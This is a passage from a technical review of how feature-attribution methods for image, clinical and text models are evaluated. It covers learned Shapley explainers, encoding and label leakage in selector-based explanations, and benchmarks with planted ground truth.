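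**The competing methods ran at default settings.** KernelSHAP's default was 2,440 subsets per image. Covert and colleagues later found that it needed more than 100,000 to converge for a vision transformer with the same number of patches. The number for a ResNet-50 may differ, but the KernelSHAP maps in the FastSHAP study look noisy, which is consistent with too few samples. The study therefore compared a carefully trained explainer with a sampling method stopped early. This is a reasonable test of what users get from the packages, but it doesn't show how well KernelSHAP can do.

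**Adding up pixel scores may not suit every method.** Summing integrated-gradients scores over the pixels in each superpixel can rank superpixels differently from treating each one as a single feature. The effect could be larger for SmoothGrad. If the sums kept the signs, positive and negative gradients within a superpixel would have cancelled, which might explain SmoothGrad's near-random result. FastSHAP avoided this problem because it learned to score superpixels directly.

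Jethani and colleagues left out the efficiency correction for images, but applying it to a finished explanation wouldn't change the ranking.

### Separating the value function from the learning

FastSHAP uses a surrogate model to handle removed features, whereas ordinary KernelSHAP fills them with zeros. FastSHAP also learns to produce explanations instead of estimating each one by sampling. KernelSHAP-S uses the surrogate but still samples, so comparing it with the other two methods roughly separates the effects of these two differences.

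| Change | CIFAR-10 exclusion | CIFAR-10 inclusion | Imagenette exclusion | Imagenette inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero fill to surrogate (KernelSHAP to KernelSHAP-S) | −0.10 | +0.08 | −0.07 | +0.05 |
| Sampling to learning (KernelSHAP-S to FastSHAP) | −0.12 | −0.08 | −0.10 | −0.03 |

A lower exclusion area is better, so the surrogate improved all four results. It accounts for a little under half of FastSHAP's advantage over KernelSHAP on exclusion. Learning accounts for the rest, but it made inclusion worse. On CIFAR-10, learning cancelled all of the surrogate's improvement in inclusion, leaving FastSHAP's score level with ordinary KernelSHAP's.

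Some of the surrogate's benefit probably comes from its similarity to the evaluator. A second test that ran the original model on zero-filled images would help show how much. If ordinary KernelSHAP overtook KernelSHAP-S in that test, the benefit would come from the match between method and test.

The effect of learning is harder to interpret. FastSHAP and KernelSHAP-S estimate the same Shapley values, yet FastSHAP leads clearly on exclusion and KernelSHAP-S on inclusion. At least one of them must therefore be some distance from the exact values, but the curves don't reveal which. The difference could be due to smoothness. FastSHAP highlights whole objects, and removing a whole object leaves the evaluator little to classify. The superpixels that KernelSHAP-S ranks highest are scattered, so they may cover several parts of the image and make it easier to classify from a few pieces. One could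 test this explanation by running KernelSHAP-S with 100,000 or more subsets on a small number of images. If its curves moved towards FastSHAP's as the noise disappeared, FastSHAP's advantage on exclusion would come from more accurate Shapley values. Otherwise, it would come from smoothing.

### Did the order hold in later work?

Covert and colleagues adapted FastSHAP to vision transformers under the name ViT Shapley. The explainer uses the same loss as FastSHAP and scores 196 patches for every class. The researchers hid patches by excluding them from the model's self-attention. They fine-tuned each classifier on randomly masked images and used the result as the value function.

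They tested it on Imagenette, MURA (a collection of X-rays of bones and joints labelled normal or abnormal), and photographs of 37 breeds of cats and dogs. The table shows areas under the curves for the probability of the true class. RISE averages the model's predictions over 2,000 random masks to score each patch. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output back through the network's layers according to fixed rules.

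| Method | Imagenette deletion | Imagenette insertion | MURA deletion | MURA insertion | Pets deletion | Pets insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Shapley | 0.691 | 0.985 | 0.307 | 0.971 | 0.388 | 0.945 |
| RISE | 0.860 | 0.977 | 0.573 | 0.957 | 0.505 | 0.946 |
| LRP | 0.779 | 0.967 | 0.551 | 0.900 | 0.466 | 0.890 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.930 | 0.967 | 0.796 | 0.897 | 0.802 | 0.899 |
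| Random order | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.847 | 0.849 | 0.845 | 0.848 |

ViT Shapley, the learned explainer, again beat integrated gradients on every dataset, by a large margin on deletion and a smaller one on insertion. RISE matched ViT Shapley on insertion for the pet photographs. Results were similar for smaller and larger transformers. Unlike the FastSHAP study, this one included a random order, so the scores can be compared with chance. On Imagenette deletion, integrated gradients improved on chance by 0.02 and ViT Shapley by 0.26.

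The objections to the FastSHAP comparison apply more strongly here, because the evaluator is the same network that supplied the explainer's training target, rather than a similar one. Integrated gradients used only 10 samples per image, while Sundararajan and colleagues found that it usually needs at least 20. The removal tables leave out KernelSHAP, so we can't tell from them whether it still leads on insertion. Covert and colleagues did find that ViT Shapley's estimates were about as close to the true values as those from KernelSHAP with 120,000 model evaluations.

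SmoothGrad's results in the same study show how much a method's settings can affect its score. The main comparison applied SmoothGrad to the patch embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each patch inside the network, and its deletion area on Imagenette was 0.942, close to chance. Applied to pixels, it scored 0.779, the same as LRP. This difference of 0.16 is larger than the 0.09 between ViT Shapley and the next-best methods.

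Covert and colleagues also checked whether the result depended on the evaluator. They measured accuracy as important patches disappeared, using four different procedures:

- With the fine-tuned classifier, ViT Shapley caused the fastest fall in accuracy.
- With a separate evaluator trained directly on masked images, it did so again.
- With retraining on the altered images, as in ROAR, several other methods caused a faster fall.
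- With retraining but without the information about where each patch belongs, ViT Shapley was fastest again when few patches were missing.

The second result partly answers the objection about the shared network, because the separate evaluator had no connection to the original classifier. But it was still trained on random masks, so it treats missing patches in broadly the same way as ViT Shapley. Covert and colleagues attribute the third result to the shape of the removed area, which can reveal the object to a retrained model. The fourth result supports their explanation, although removing position information also changes what the model can learn from the remaining patches. ViT Shapley therefore ranks first with evaluators trained on random masks, but not in every reasonable removal test.

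The two studies share two authors, a loss function and most of their evaluation design, so they are not independent confirmations. More recent work doesn't always use removal curves. *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025) presents another transformer that explains its predictions in one pass, and measures how much its ten highest-scored patches overlap with KernelSHAP's, computed with 500 masks per image. This overlap shows how closely the explainer matches KernelSHAP, but can't show which does better when patches are removed.

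High removal scores are also limited as evidence because a method can optimise for them directly. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) optimised attribution maps for the insertion curve. The maps with the highest insertion scores largely bypassed the features behind the original prediction.

In the image experiments published so far, learned Shapley explainers beat integrated gradients when the evaluator was trained on randomly masked images, most clearly on the exclusion curve. Whether they also beat KernelSHAP depends on the curve, and none of the removal results here includes a KernelSHAP run that had clearly converged.

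## How learned explainers can score well without explaining the model

L2X and similar feature selectors train together with a predictor network, which tries to classify each input from the selected features alone. High accuracy suggests that the selector found the features that matter, but the selector can also learn to signal the class to the predictor through its choice of features. Jethani and colleagues call this "encoding" in *Have We Learned to Explain?*

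### One pixel per class

Suppose a selector keeps one pixel of each photograph and replaces the rest with a fill value that never occurs in real photographs. Half of the photographs show cats and half show dogs. The top-left and top-right corner pixels are black in every photograph, so neither carries any information about the animal.

The selector receives the whole photograph, so it can recognise the animal. It keeps the left corner for cats and the right corner for dogs, and the predictor learns to answer "cat" when it receives the left corner. The predictor is then correct every time, and no other selection can score higher on the training objective. But a user would see a black corner highlighted as the reason for the classification.

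Jethani and colleagues prove that joint training produces such codes when it reaches its optimum. If the input fully determines the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and the objective penalises each selected feature, the best solution selects at most one feature per input. Slightly larger selections can also convey how certain the classification is. An image of 784 pixels has 307,721 possible selections of up to two pixels, and each can represent a different set of class probabilities.

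Joint training can also hide features that determine which other features matter. For a patient with chest pain, the level of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative. A selector can return the scan or the X-ray and leave out troponin, because its choice already reveals whether troponin was high.

### REAL-X and EVAL-X

EVAL-X is an evaluator trained on the true labels with random masks that keep each feature with probability one half. Under these masks, a kept corner pixel is unrelated to the class, so EVAL-X would give "cat" and "dog" 50% each given only that pixel. REAL-X trains its own predictor in the same way, so the selector must choose features whose values are informative.

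Jethani and colleagues compared the methods on MNIST, a set of 70,000 handwritten digits. BASE-X is a version of REAL-X that trains both networks jointly, to separate the effect of joint training from the effect of the optimisation procedure. A classifier using all the pixels reached 97.8%.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
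| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |

L2X selected one pixel per image, and under EVAL-X its accuracy fell to about chance. The difference between REAL-X and BASE-X is the best evidence that separate training helps, because the two methods are otherwise alike.

The experiment probably exaggerates the problem somewhat. For each method, Jethani and colleagues chose the smallest selection that kept accuracy within 5% of the full classifier's, which favors efficient codes. They also trained EVAL-X on images with about half of their pixels, so its predictions from a few pixels are extrapolations. The result for L2X still holds, because one pixel can't distinguish ten digits, but the exact figures for INVASE and BASE-X are less certain.

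REAL-X's 7-point drop needs a different explanation, because its predictor and EVAL-X train on the same kind of masks. The selector probably learned to exploit errors specific to its own predictor.

The results were similar on chest X-rays, where the task was to recognise an enlarged heart. L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0% under EVAL-X, and BASE-X's from 74.3% to 51.7%. With 300 test images, neither EVAL-X accuracy is clearly better than guessing. Two radiologists also ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected regions were sufficient for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, followed by BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57. These ranks measure how plausible the explanations look to an expert, not how faithful they are to a model.

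Jethani and colleagues also built three synthetic datasets in which one of 11 features determines which of the others affect the label. REAL-X always selected this deciding feature, while the other methods selected it for 24% to 62% of inputs. REAL-X selected more irrelevant features than INVASE and BASE-X, but fewer than L2X. On the first dataset, irrelevant features made up 10.7% of REAL-X's selections, compared with 1.3% for INVASE and BASE-X and 22.0% for L2X.

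Because there were only 11 features, EVAL-X could be checked against 2,048 separate models, one for each subset of features. EVAL-X underestimated AUROC, which measures how well the selected features separate the classes (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), by at most 0.027. The methods ranked in the same order, except that INVASE and L2X swapped places on one dataset. This is good evidence for EVAL-X on small problems, but it doesn't cover images, where most subsets never occur in training.

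### Encoding that survives separate training

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give encoding a precise definition. Let $x_v$ be the values of the selected features, and let $E_v$ equal 1 when the explainer selects exactly the set $v$. An explanation encodes if

$$P(y\mid x_v=a,\ E_v=1)\neq P(y\mid x_v=a)$$

for selections that occur with positive probability. In the cat and dog example, a black left corner leaves the probability of "cat" at 50%, but knowing that the selector chose this corner raises it to 100%.

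Their main example uses three fair coins, $a$, $b$ and $c$, with values 0 or 1. The label copies $a$ if $c=1$ and $b$ if $c=0$, each with probability 0.9. An explanation that returns $a$ when $c=1$ and $b$ when $c=0$ encodes, because its choice of coin reveals the value of $c$, which the explanation doesn't show.

EVAL-X scores an explanation by the average log-probability that it gives to the true label. From $a$ alone, the best prediction is that the label equals $a$ with probability 0.7. When $c=1$, the label actually equals $a$ with probability 0.9, so the encoding explanation scores $0.9\ln 0.7+0.1\ln 0.3\approx-0.44$. The same calculation gives the other scores:

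| Explanation | Encodes? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ and the coin that the label copies | No | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Only the coin that the label copies | Yes | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| Always $a$ | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Always $c$ | No | −0.69 | −0.69 |

EVAL-X ranks the complete explanation first, and Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes. But if the explainer may return only one coin, the encoding explanation scores highest. ROAR does worse because it gives the encoding explanation the best possible score. Once the coin that the label copies is removed, nothing left predicts the label.

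STRIPE-X, the remedy Puli and colleagues propose, subtracts a penalty from the score for any information about the label that the selection adds beyond the selected values. The penalty is this mutual information, 0.102 in this example, multiplied by a weight of 20. Any error in estimating the information is also multiplied by 20, so a poor estimate could give a good explanation a low score.

REAL-X is vulnerable to this type of encoding. When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to one feature on similar simulated data, it gave the encoding explanation for at least 80% of inputs. They also built images from four patches, in which a colour determined which of two animal pictures set the label. REAL-X gave the encoding explanation for every image when it was limited to one patch. Separate training prevents arbitrary codes such as corner pixels, but a tight limit on the number of features can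 still force the explainer to leave out a relevant one.

Exact Shapley values can have the same problem. For $a=1$, $b=0$ and $c=1$, the Shapley values for the probability that the label is 1 are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2. The full list shows that $c$ matters, but a user who keeps only the top feature gets $a$, and would get $b$ if $c$ were 0. This is the same encoding explanation as before. So a study that reduces any method's scores to a short list of top features should check for encoding, even if the method involves no training.

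An explanation can also score well on EVAL-X without reflecting the model. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed this on film reviews in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. For each review, they took a classifier's predicted label and highlighted the tokens (words or parts of words) most typical of that label in the training data. EVAL-X reached 83.7% accuracy with ten tokens and 92.4% with 100, compared with 92.5% for the classifier on full reviews. The highlighted words do predict the label, which is what EVAL-X was designed to measure. But the procedure uses only the classifier's predicted label, so it would highlight the same words for a classifier that reached that label by relying on punctuation.

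Hsia and colleagues also trained four imitations of the evaluator and used them to choose tokens. A single token chosen this way gave 84.0% accuracy under the real EVAL-X, compared with 61.5% for the most typical token. Explainers can therefore exploit an evaluator they have no access to if they train against a network of the same kind, as REAL-X does.

### Explanations made for the true label

Encoding can't make the label more predictable than the full input does, because the selector has only the input. An explanation that uses the true label can, and Jethani and colleagues call this label leakage in *Don't be fooled*. It can affect any method that computes separate scores for each class, including SHAP, integrated gradients and FastSHAP.

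Suppose a hospital readmits half of its patients within a month. Finding A occurs in 80% of the patients it readmits and 20% of the others. Finding B occurs in 20% of the patients it readmits and 80% of the others, and the two findings are independent within each group. A patient with both findings has a 50% chance of readmission, because A raises the chance as much as B lowers it.

If the hospital readmitted this patient, an explanation for the class "readmitted" ranks A first, and A alone gives an 80% probability of readmission. If it didn't, an explanation for "not readmitted" ranks B first, and B alone gives an 80% probability of no readmission. In both cases, one finding seems to predict the outcome better than the two together, but only because the outcome determined which finding to show. Over all patients, including those without one or both findings, the average log-probability of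 the true outcome is −0.28 from the top finding and −0.37 from both.

Jethani and colleagues prove three lemmas about this:

- If a method explains the true label, its selected features can predict that label better, on average, than the full input does.
- If the explanation depends only on the input, this can't happen on average for any data.
- If a method explains the predicted class, it falls under the second lemma, but for individual inputs it can still make that class look more likely than the full input does.

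The patient with both findings illustrates the third lemma. Whichever class the model predicts, that class has a probability of 80% given the highlighted finding alone, but 50% given the full record. A doctor who reads only the highlighted part of a record could become too confident.

As an alternative, Jethani and colleagues propose SHAP-KL and a learned version, FastSHAP-KL. Both compute one set of Shapley values for all classes, using the value function

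$$v(S)=-D_{\text{KL}}\big(g(x)\,\|\,g(x_S)\big)$$

where $g$ is the masked-input surrogate. A subset gets a high value if its prediction is close to the prediction from the full input. This changes the question as well as preventing leakage. For the patient with both findings, SHAP-KL gives A and B scores of zero, since adding the first moves the prediction away from 50% and adding the second moves it back. A doctor who wants to know what raised or lowered the risk would learn more from the ordinary Shapley values of +0.3 and −0.3.

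On three clinical datasets, the evaluator predicted the true label better from the top features of many class-specific methods than from the full input. Some of this improvement could be evaluator error, since the evaluator may predict better from certain partial inputs. SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL provide a rough check, because the second lemma implies that any improvement for them must be error. Their improvement was smaller, which suggests that leakage was the main cause for the other methods.

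### Ten methods on clinical data

The same study then compared ten methods using the predicted class, which prevents the true label from leaking. The tasks were to detect a heart conduction disorder in ECGs, grade diabetic eye disease in retinal images, and use discharge notes to predict readmission within 30 days. The table shows the area under the inclusion curve, measured as the log-probability of the true label. Scores closer to zero are better. SHAP-S is SHAP with a masked-input surrogate.

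| Method | ECGs | Retinal images | Discharge notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X (learned) | −0.068 | −1.879 | failed to train |
| GradCAM | −0.069 | −1.988 | not applicable |
| SHAP-KL | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
| FastSHAP-KL (learned) | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |
| FastSHAP (learned) | −0.088 | −1.851 | −0.627 |
| LIME | −0.095 | −1.594 | −0.614 |
| SHAP-S | −0.095 | −1.623 | −0.614 |
| SHAP | −0.097 | −1.598 | −0.615 |
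| Integrated gradients | −0.128 | −1.443 | −0.635 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.130 | −1.718 | −0.634 |

No family of methods is best on all three types of data. Integrated gradients is second best on retinal images, second worst on ECGs and worst on the notes. REAL-X is best on ECGs but second worst on retinal images, and it failed to train on the notes with all five penalty settings the researchers tried. FastSHAP does better than integrated gradients on ECGs and notes but clearly worse on retinal images, whereas in the photograph experiments it did better on both datasets.

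The gap between the best and worst methods also varies by dataset. On the notes, the best and worst scores correspond to typical probabilities of 54% and 53% for the true outcome, so the ranking has little practical meaning. On ECGs, they correspond to 93% and 88%, but the 95% intervals for the top four methods overlap.

On the retinal images, five of the ten methods scored below −1.609. If the model used the dataset's standard five severity grades, that is the score for giving each grade a probability of 20%. Explanations that hide contrary evidence can cause such low scores by making the evaluator overconfident. Another possible cause is that the evaluator handles masked retinal images badly, and Puli and colleagues cite this experiment as an example of that error. The retinal ranking therefore needs confirmation with a second evaluator.

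The measure favors some methods over others. Jethani and colleagues show that the method with the best possible score preserves the full distribution over classes, which REAL-X, SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL try to do. But SHAP-KL scored slightly worse than SHAP-S on the notes, so this theoretical advantage doesn't guarantee a better score.

### Checks for a learned explainer

Integrated gradients computes each explanation from the model itself, while a learned explainer can go wrong in training and still produce plausible scores. A comparison should include several checks for such failures.

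A flexible explainer network can memorise the explanations of its training inputs. To detect this, researchers should compare its attributions with converged Shapley values on both training and held-out inputs. If the error is much larger on the held-out inputs, the explainer has overfitted. Near-duplicates, such as two scans of one patient, should be kept together in either the training set or the held-out set.

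The training seed can affect a learned explainer's individual explanations. Testing only one trained explainer can hide this, because it usually gives the same scores every time it explains an input. In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) compared explainers from separate training runs for two text classifiers. The correlation between runs was 0.77 for one classifier and 0.76 for the other. A study should therefore report results from explainers trained with several seeds.

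**Shifted data.** Suppose a lender trains an explainer during a boom, when few applicants have missed payments, and uses it in a recession. The lending model hasn't changed, so integrated gradients still computes correct scores by its own definition, but the learned explainer has to extrapolate from the few similar applicants in its training data. A researcher can test for this by setting aside an unusual group, such as applicants with several missed payments, and measuring the explainer's error on that group separately.

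An explanation of a model should change if the model does. Sarpong and Commey summarise two tests of this that Adebayo and colleagues introduced in 2018. The first replaces the model's trained weights with random ones, and the second trains the model on shuffled labels. In both cases, the attributions should change substantially. Guided backpropagation and deconvolution, two older methods for explaining image classifiers, failed the first test. Sarpong and Commey consider passing both tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can do so and still be uninformative.

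Researchers often randomise the weights in stages, starting with the layer nearest the output, and compare the new attributions with the original ones. *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* (2023) did this for an image classifier and found that the correlation between the new and original maps fell as it randomised more layers. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) randomised only the last layer and compared several methods. The rank correlation between the old and new explanations was 0.11 for SHAP, 0.30 for integrated gradients and 0.49 for removing one feature at a time.

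SHAP's lower correlation does not show that it is more faithful. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that random noise in an explanation improves its result, since noise differs from one run to the next. It also shows that randomising the top layers leaves some of the network's activity nearly unchanged, so a good explanation may keep some similarity. A simple control for noise is to explain the original model twice with different seeds. If those two explanations also have a correlation of 0.11, the test does not show whether SHAP responds to the model.

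Learned explainers need a different version of the model randomisation test. FastSHAP's explainer takes only the input, so if a researcher randomises the model and reruns the same explainer, the scores stay identical. The explainer therefore fails the test even if it was accurate for the original model. For a fair test, the researcher needs to train a new surrogate and a new explainer for each randomised model, then compare the change in scores with the variation between training seeds. At the speed of the Imagenette experiment, four randomised models would take almost ten hours.

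Retraining an explainer after changing the model also shows whether it learns from the model. FastSHAP's surrogate copies the model's outputs, so its training targets change with the model. A REAL-X explainer trained on the true labels would stay the same apart from random variation, because its training never involves the model.

### Importance scores without the model

*ExplainerPFN* (Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) estimates feature importance without running the model. Its network takes a table of inputs and the model's predictions for them, and outputs an estimated Shapley value for every feature of every row. It's meant for people who can't query the model, such as an auditor who has only a lender's past decisions.

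ExplainerPFN trains entirely on synthetic data. For each training task, a random causal graph generates a table, a small neural network learns to predict one of its columns, and standard software computes that network's Shapley values. After training on many tasks, ExplainerPFN can process a new table without further training. It then adjusts its scores to add up to the change in the prediction, so their completeness is not evidence that they are correct.

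ExplainerPFN's basic difficulty is that it has to give the same scores to models with identical predictions, even if the correct attributions differ. For example, $2x_1$, $2x_2$ and $x_1+x_2$ have different attributions but make the same predictions when the two features are always equal. If the three types of model were equally common in its training, ExplainerPFN would tend towards the average of their attributions, which is right only for $x_1+x_2$. Fonseca and Stoyanovich acknowledge this, and aim for explanations that are "true to the data" rather than "true to the model".

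On random forests trained on 11 real datasets, the correlation between ExplainerPFN and SHAP ranged from 0.098 to 0.897, with a median of 0.443. On census data about public health insurance, the correlation was 0.32, and ExplainerPFN overstated the effect of age. Its accuracy also fell as the number of features grew.

A few real explanations can be more useful. A similar network given ten examples of SHAP values from the random forest did better on 7 of the 11 datasets, but with only two examples it did worse on 10 of them. No method with two examples had a correlation above 0.413 in the random-forest results, although according to the paper's abstract two examples can be enough for high fidelity.

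The scores could still have a clear meaning if their target were Shapley values computed with the conditional value function. These depend only on how the model's predictions vary across real inputs, so the three models above would all get the same values. The paper's formulas use the conditional value function, but standard SHAP software usually uses the marginal one, which can give different Shapley values for models that make identical predictions on real inputs. If the training and test values came from such software, ExplainerPFN's inputs don't determine the values it was trained and tested on.

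FastSHAP is also an alternative under the conditional definition. Fonseca and Stoyanovich say that existing methods can't work without access to the model, but FastSHAP's surrogate can learn from stored inputs and predictions, so an auditor with enough records could train it without making new queries. Its scores would have the same limitation, since they couldn't distinguish between models that agree on all the records. This matters a great deal in a discrimination audit, because if postcode and ethnicity almost always coincide in the data, neither method can show which of the two the lender's model uses.

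ExplainerPFN would probably pass the weight-randomisation test, because random weights change the predictions it receives. But it can't distinguish $2x_1$ from $2x_2$ when the two features are always equal. A more demanding test would check whether the explanations differ for two models that make the same predictions from different features.

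## Tests in which the important features are known in advance

A removal test judges an explanation indirectly, by how a model's performance changes. Researchers can check an explanation directly if they build the data or the model themselves, so that they know in advance which features are important. This knowledge is called a planted ground truth.

### Planting the answer in the data or in the model

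The simpler approach is to generate labels from a few chosen features, add irrelevant ones, train a model and check whether each method gives the chosen features the highest scores. This works only if the trained model uses the features that generated the labels.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, showed how that can fail. They trained a network on two images, each with one object in the centre and another near the edge. The objects were rectangular in one image and round in the other, so either object alone was enough to distinguish the classes. The network classified both images correctly, even when only the edge objects were visible. With only the central objects visible, it got one of the two right, no better than chance. An explanation that highlighted both objects would match the planted answer but misdescribe the network. The example used only two training images,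 so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

Researchers can instead set the model's weights by hand. They then know exactly how the model computes its output, although a hand-set network may not behave like a trained one.

### A network that counts coloured pixels

The main network that Zhang and colleagues built identifies the most common colour in an image. Each image has four patches in different colours on a dark grey background (RGB 20, 20, 20). Each pixel inside a patch is equally likely to be the patch's colour or the background's.

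The network detects colours with ReLU units. For a whole number $x$, the function

$$I_{>i}(x)=\text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x-i)-\text{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

equals 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$, and 0 otherwise. Therefore

$$I_N(x)=\text{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x)-I_{>N}(x)\big)$$

equals 1 only if $x=N$. For $N=5$, an input of 5 gives $1-0=1$, and an input of 6 gives $1-1=0$. A detector for orange, with colour values of (255, 127, 0), combines three of these units:

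$$C(r,g,b)=\text{ReLU}\big(I_{255}(r)+I_{127}(g)+I_0(b)-2\big)$$

An orange pixel gives $3-2=1$, while a pixel that matches on only two values gives 0. Later layers count the detections of each colour, and a softmax turns the four counts into class probabilities.

Each pixel of the winning colour adds one to that colour's count, so its value in the planted answer is +1. Pixels of the other three colours get −1 because they count towards competing classes, and background pixels get 0.

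To imitate how trained networks fail on unfamiliar inputs, Zhang and colleagues added channels that activate for any colour other than the four patch colours and the background. They connected these channels to the counting layers at random.

Zhang and colleagues scored each method by F1, which combines precision and recall, and set the pass mark at 0.5. Precision is the share of the total attribution that falls on the relevant pixels. Recall is the average score of the relevant pixels, after scaling the largest score to 1, so it penalises uneven scores. If a method gives one of ten relevant pixels a score of 1, the other nine 0.1 and everything else 0, it ranks every relevant pixel above every irrelevant one, but its F1 is only 0.32, below the pass mark.

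The table ranks eight methods by F1 score on the winning colour's pixels and by the two removal tests. IBA limits the information passing through an inner layer of the network, and ExPerturb searches for a small image region that preserves the output. Occlusion covers one small area at a time.

| Method | F1 | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| IBA | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| Guided backpropagation | 3 | 5 | 4 |
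| ExPerturb | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| DeepSHAP | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Occlusion | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| GradCAM | 8 | 4 | 6 |

Integrated gradients ranks seventh by F1 but first on both removal tests. Zhang and colleagues report rank correlations with F1 of 0.02 for insertion and 0.47 for deletion, but the ranks in the table give −0.36 and −0.19. Zhang and colleagues may have used other data, such as the results for individual images. By either set of figures, the removal tests predict the F1 ranking poorly.

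### Why integrated gradients ranked both first and seventh

The choice of reference input explains much of this result. According to the paper's main text, integrated gradients used a black reference, but the appendix lists the true background colour, dark grey. The two colours look almost the same to a person, but black activates the network's random channels. Changing a background pixel from black to grey therefore changes the output, so integrated gradients correctly gives that pixel a score relative to black. The test counts this score as an error because its planted answer is defined relative to grey. With grey as the reference, integrated gradients passed the 0.5 mark.

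The removal tests also replaced pixels with black, so they measured the kind of change that integrated gradients had explained. This probably helped integrated gradients, but it can't fully explain the result, because DeepSHAP also used a black reference and came last on insertion. When Zhang and colleagues switched off the random channels, the reported correlations with F1 rose to 0.42 for insertion and 0.61 for deletion, so unfamiliar colours account for only part of the disagreement.

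The hand-set detectors also make integrated gradients hard to compute accurately. The orange detector responds only to colours very close to its target, so it stays at zero for more than 99.7% of the straight line from grey to orange. Even with 300 evenly spaced steps, at most one gradient evaluation would fall in the remaining part. The published settings don't include the number of steps, so integration error may also have lowered the F1 score. Methods that switch whole pixels between their actual colour and grey avoid this problem. The seventh place is therefore weak evidence of how integrated gradients would rank on a smoother, trained network.

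DeepSHAP gave scores to the right pixels, but the scores often had the wrong sign. It passed when Zhang and colleagues ignored signs and failed when they scored positive or negative pixels separately. They list only a black reference for DeepSHAP, so the reference may have caused some of these errors too.

In a second task, black is the true background, and the network counts the white pixels and outputs the remainder after dividing the count by 30. DeepSHAP and integrated gradients both found the white pixels almost perfectly, and the removal rankings had correlations of 0.94 and 0.98 with F1. This agreement is nearly automatic because the adapted removal test counts the white pixels removed so far, which is the information in the planted answer.

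Zhang and colleagues use these networks only to expose failures. If a method fails on one network, it can't be faithful on every network of that type, but passing on one doesn't show that it will be faithful on others.

### Unit tests for attribution methods

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested attribution methods one small behaviour at a time, as software developers do with unit tests. They paired synthetic datasets with networks whose weights they set by hand to isolate one behaviour each. For comparison, they also trained ordinary networks on the same data.

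In one of these networks, the weight of a continuous feature $x$ depends on a yes/no feature $c$. For example, salary might affect credit scores more for older applicants. Suppose the weight is 1 when $c=0$ and 3 when $c=1$. With $x=2$ and $c=1$, the output is 6.

Lee and colleagues calculate the correct answer by setting the features to zero in a fixed order. Setting $x$ to zero first lowers the output from 6 to 0, so $x$ gets 6. Setting $c$ to zero then changes nothing, so $c$ gets 0. In the opposite order, setting $c$ to zero lowers the output from 6 to 2, so $c$ gets 4 and $x$ gets the remaining 2. Shapley values average the two orders, giving 4 to $x$ and 2 to $c$, so this test counts even exact Shapley values as wrong.

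The next table shows mean squared errors for two Shapley estimators and integrated gradients. Shapley sampling is another name for permutation sampling.

| Test | Network | Integrated gradients | Shapley sampling | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Hand-set | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| | Trained | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Interaction | Hand-set | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.128 |
| | Trained | 0.084 | 0.074 | 0.131 |
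| Cancellation | Hand-set | 0.175 | 0.055 | 0.470 |
| | Trained | 0.060 | 0.068 | 0.574 |

On the interaction test, Shapley sampling has almost the same error on both networks, as expected if the error comes mainly from the order used in the planted answer. Integrated gradients has no error on the hand-set network, probably because this network uses very large weights to switch between the two values for $x$. The switch then happens at the start of the path, when $x$ is still close to zero, so $x$ gets all the credit. A trained network can switch more gradually, and $c$ then gets some of the credit.

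In the cancellation test, a feature $c$ cancels the contribution of $x$. Lee and colleagues reverse the removal order for this test and remove $c$ first. If $x$ would add 6 and $c$ cancels it completely, the planted answer is 6 for $x$ and −6 for $c$, while the Shapley values are 3 and −3. According to Lee and colleagues, gradient-based methods give both features zero because the cancellation makes the hand-set network's gradients vanish.

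If the cancellation test used the same order as the interaction test, the planted answer would be zero for both features, and integrated gradients would match it exactly. The method's poor result on the hand-set cancellation network therefore depends on the chosen order. A fairer answer key for Shapley values would average over both orders, and one for integrated gradients would use an integral computed in many small steps.

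KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling estimate the same values, so the large gap between them must come from estimation error or different settings. Lee and colleagues attribute KernelSHAP's errors to its linear model, but too few samples is a more likely cause, because the regression gives exact Shapley values with enough feature subsets.

These tests can also uncover software faults. In one network, some features add the same amount to every class's logit, so they can't affect the class probabilities. The version of DeepLIFT in the Captum library still gave them large scores, with an average error of 62.9. The error fell to zero when Lee and colleagues explained the logits and applied the normalisation that DeepLIFT's inventors recommend.

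Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model to reply with one fixed token whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle", then measured how much attribution each method gave that word. On the most heavily fine-tuned version, Shapley sampling scored 0.669, KernelSHAP 0.135 and integrated gradients 0.040. Removing one token at a time scored a perfect 1.000, but this method measures the same effect that the fine-tuning created. On a more lightly tuned version, no method scored above 0.08.

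### A 2026 comparison on tabular data

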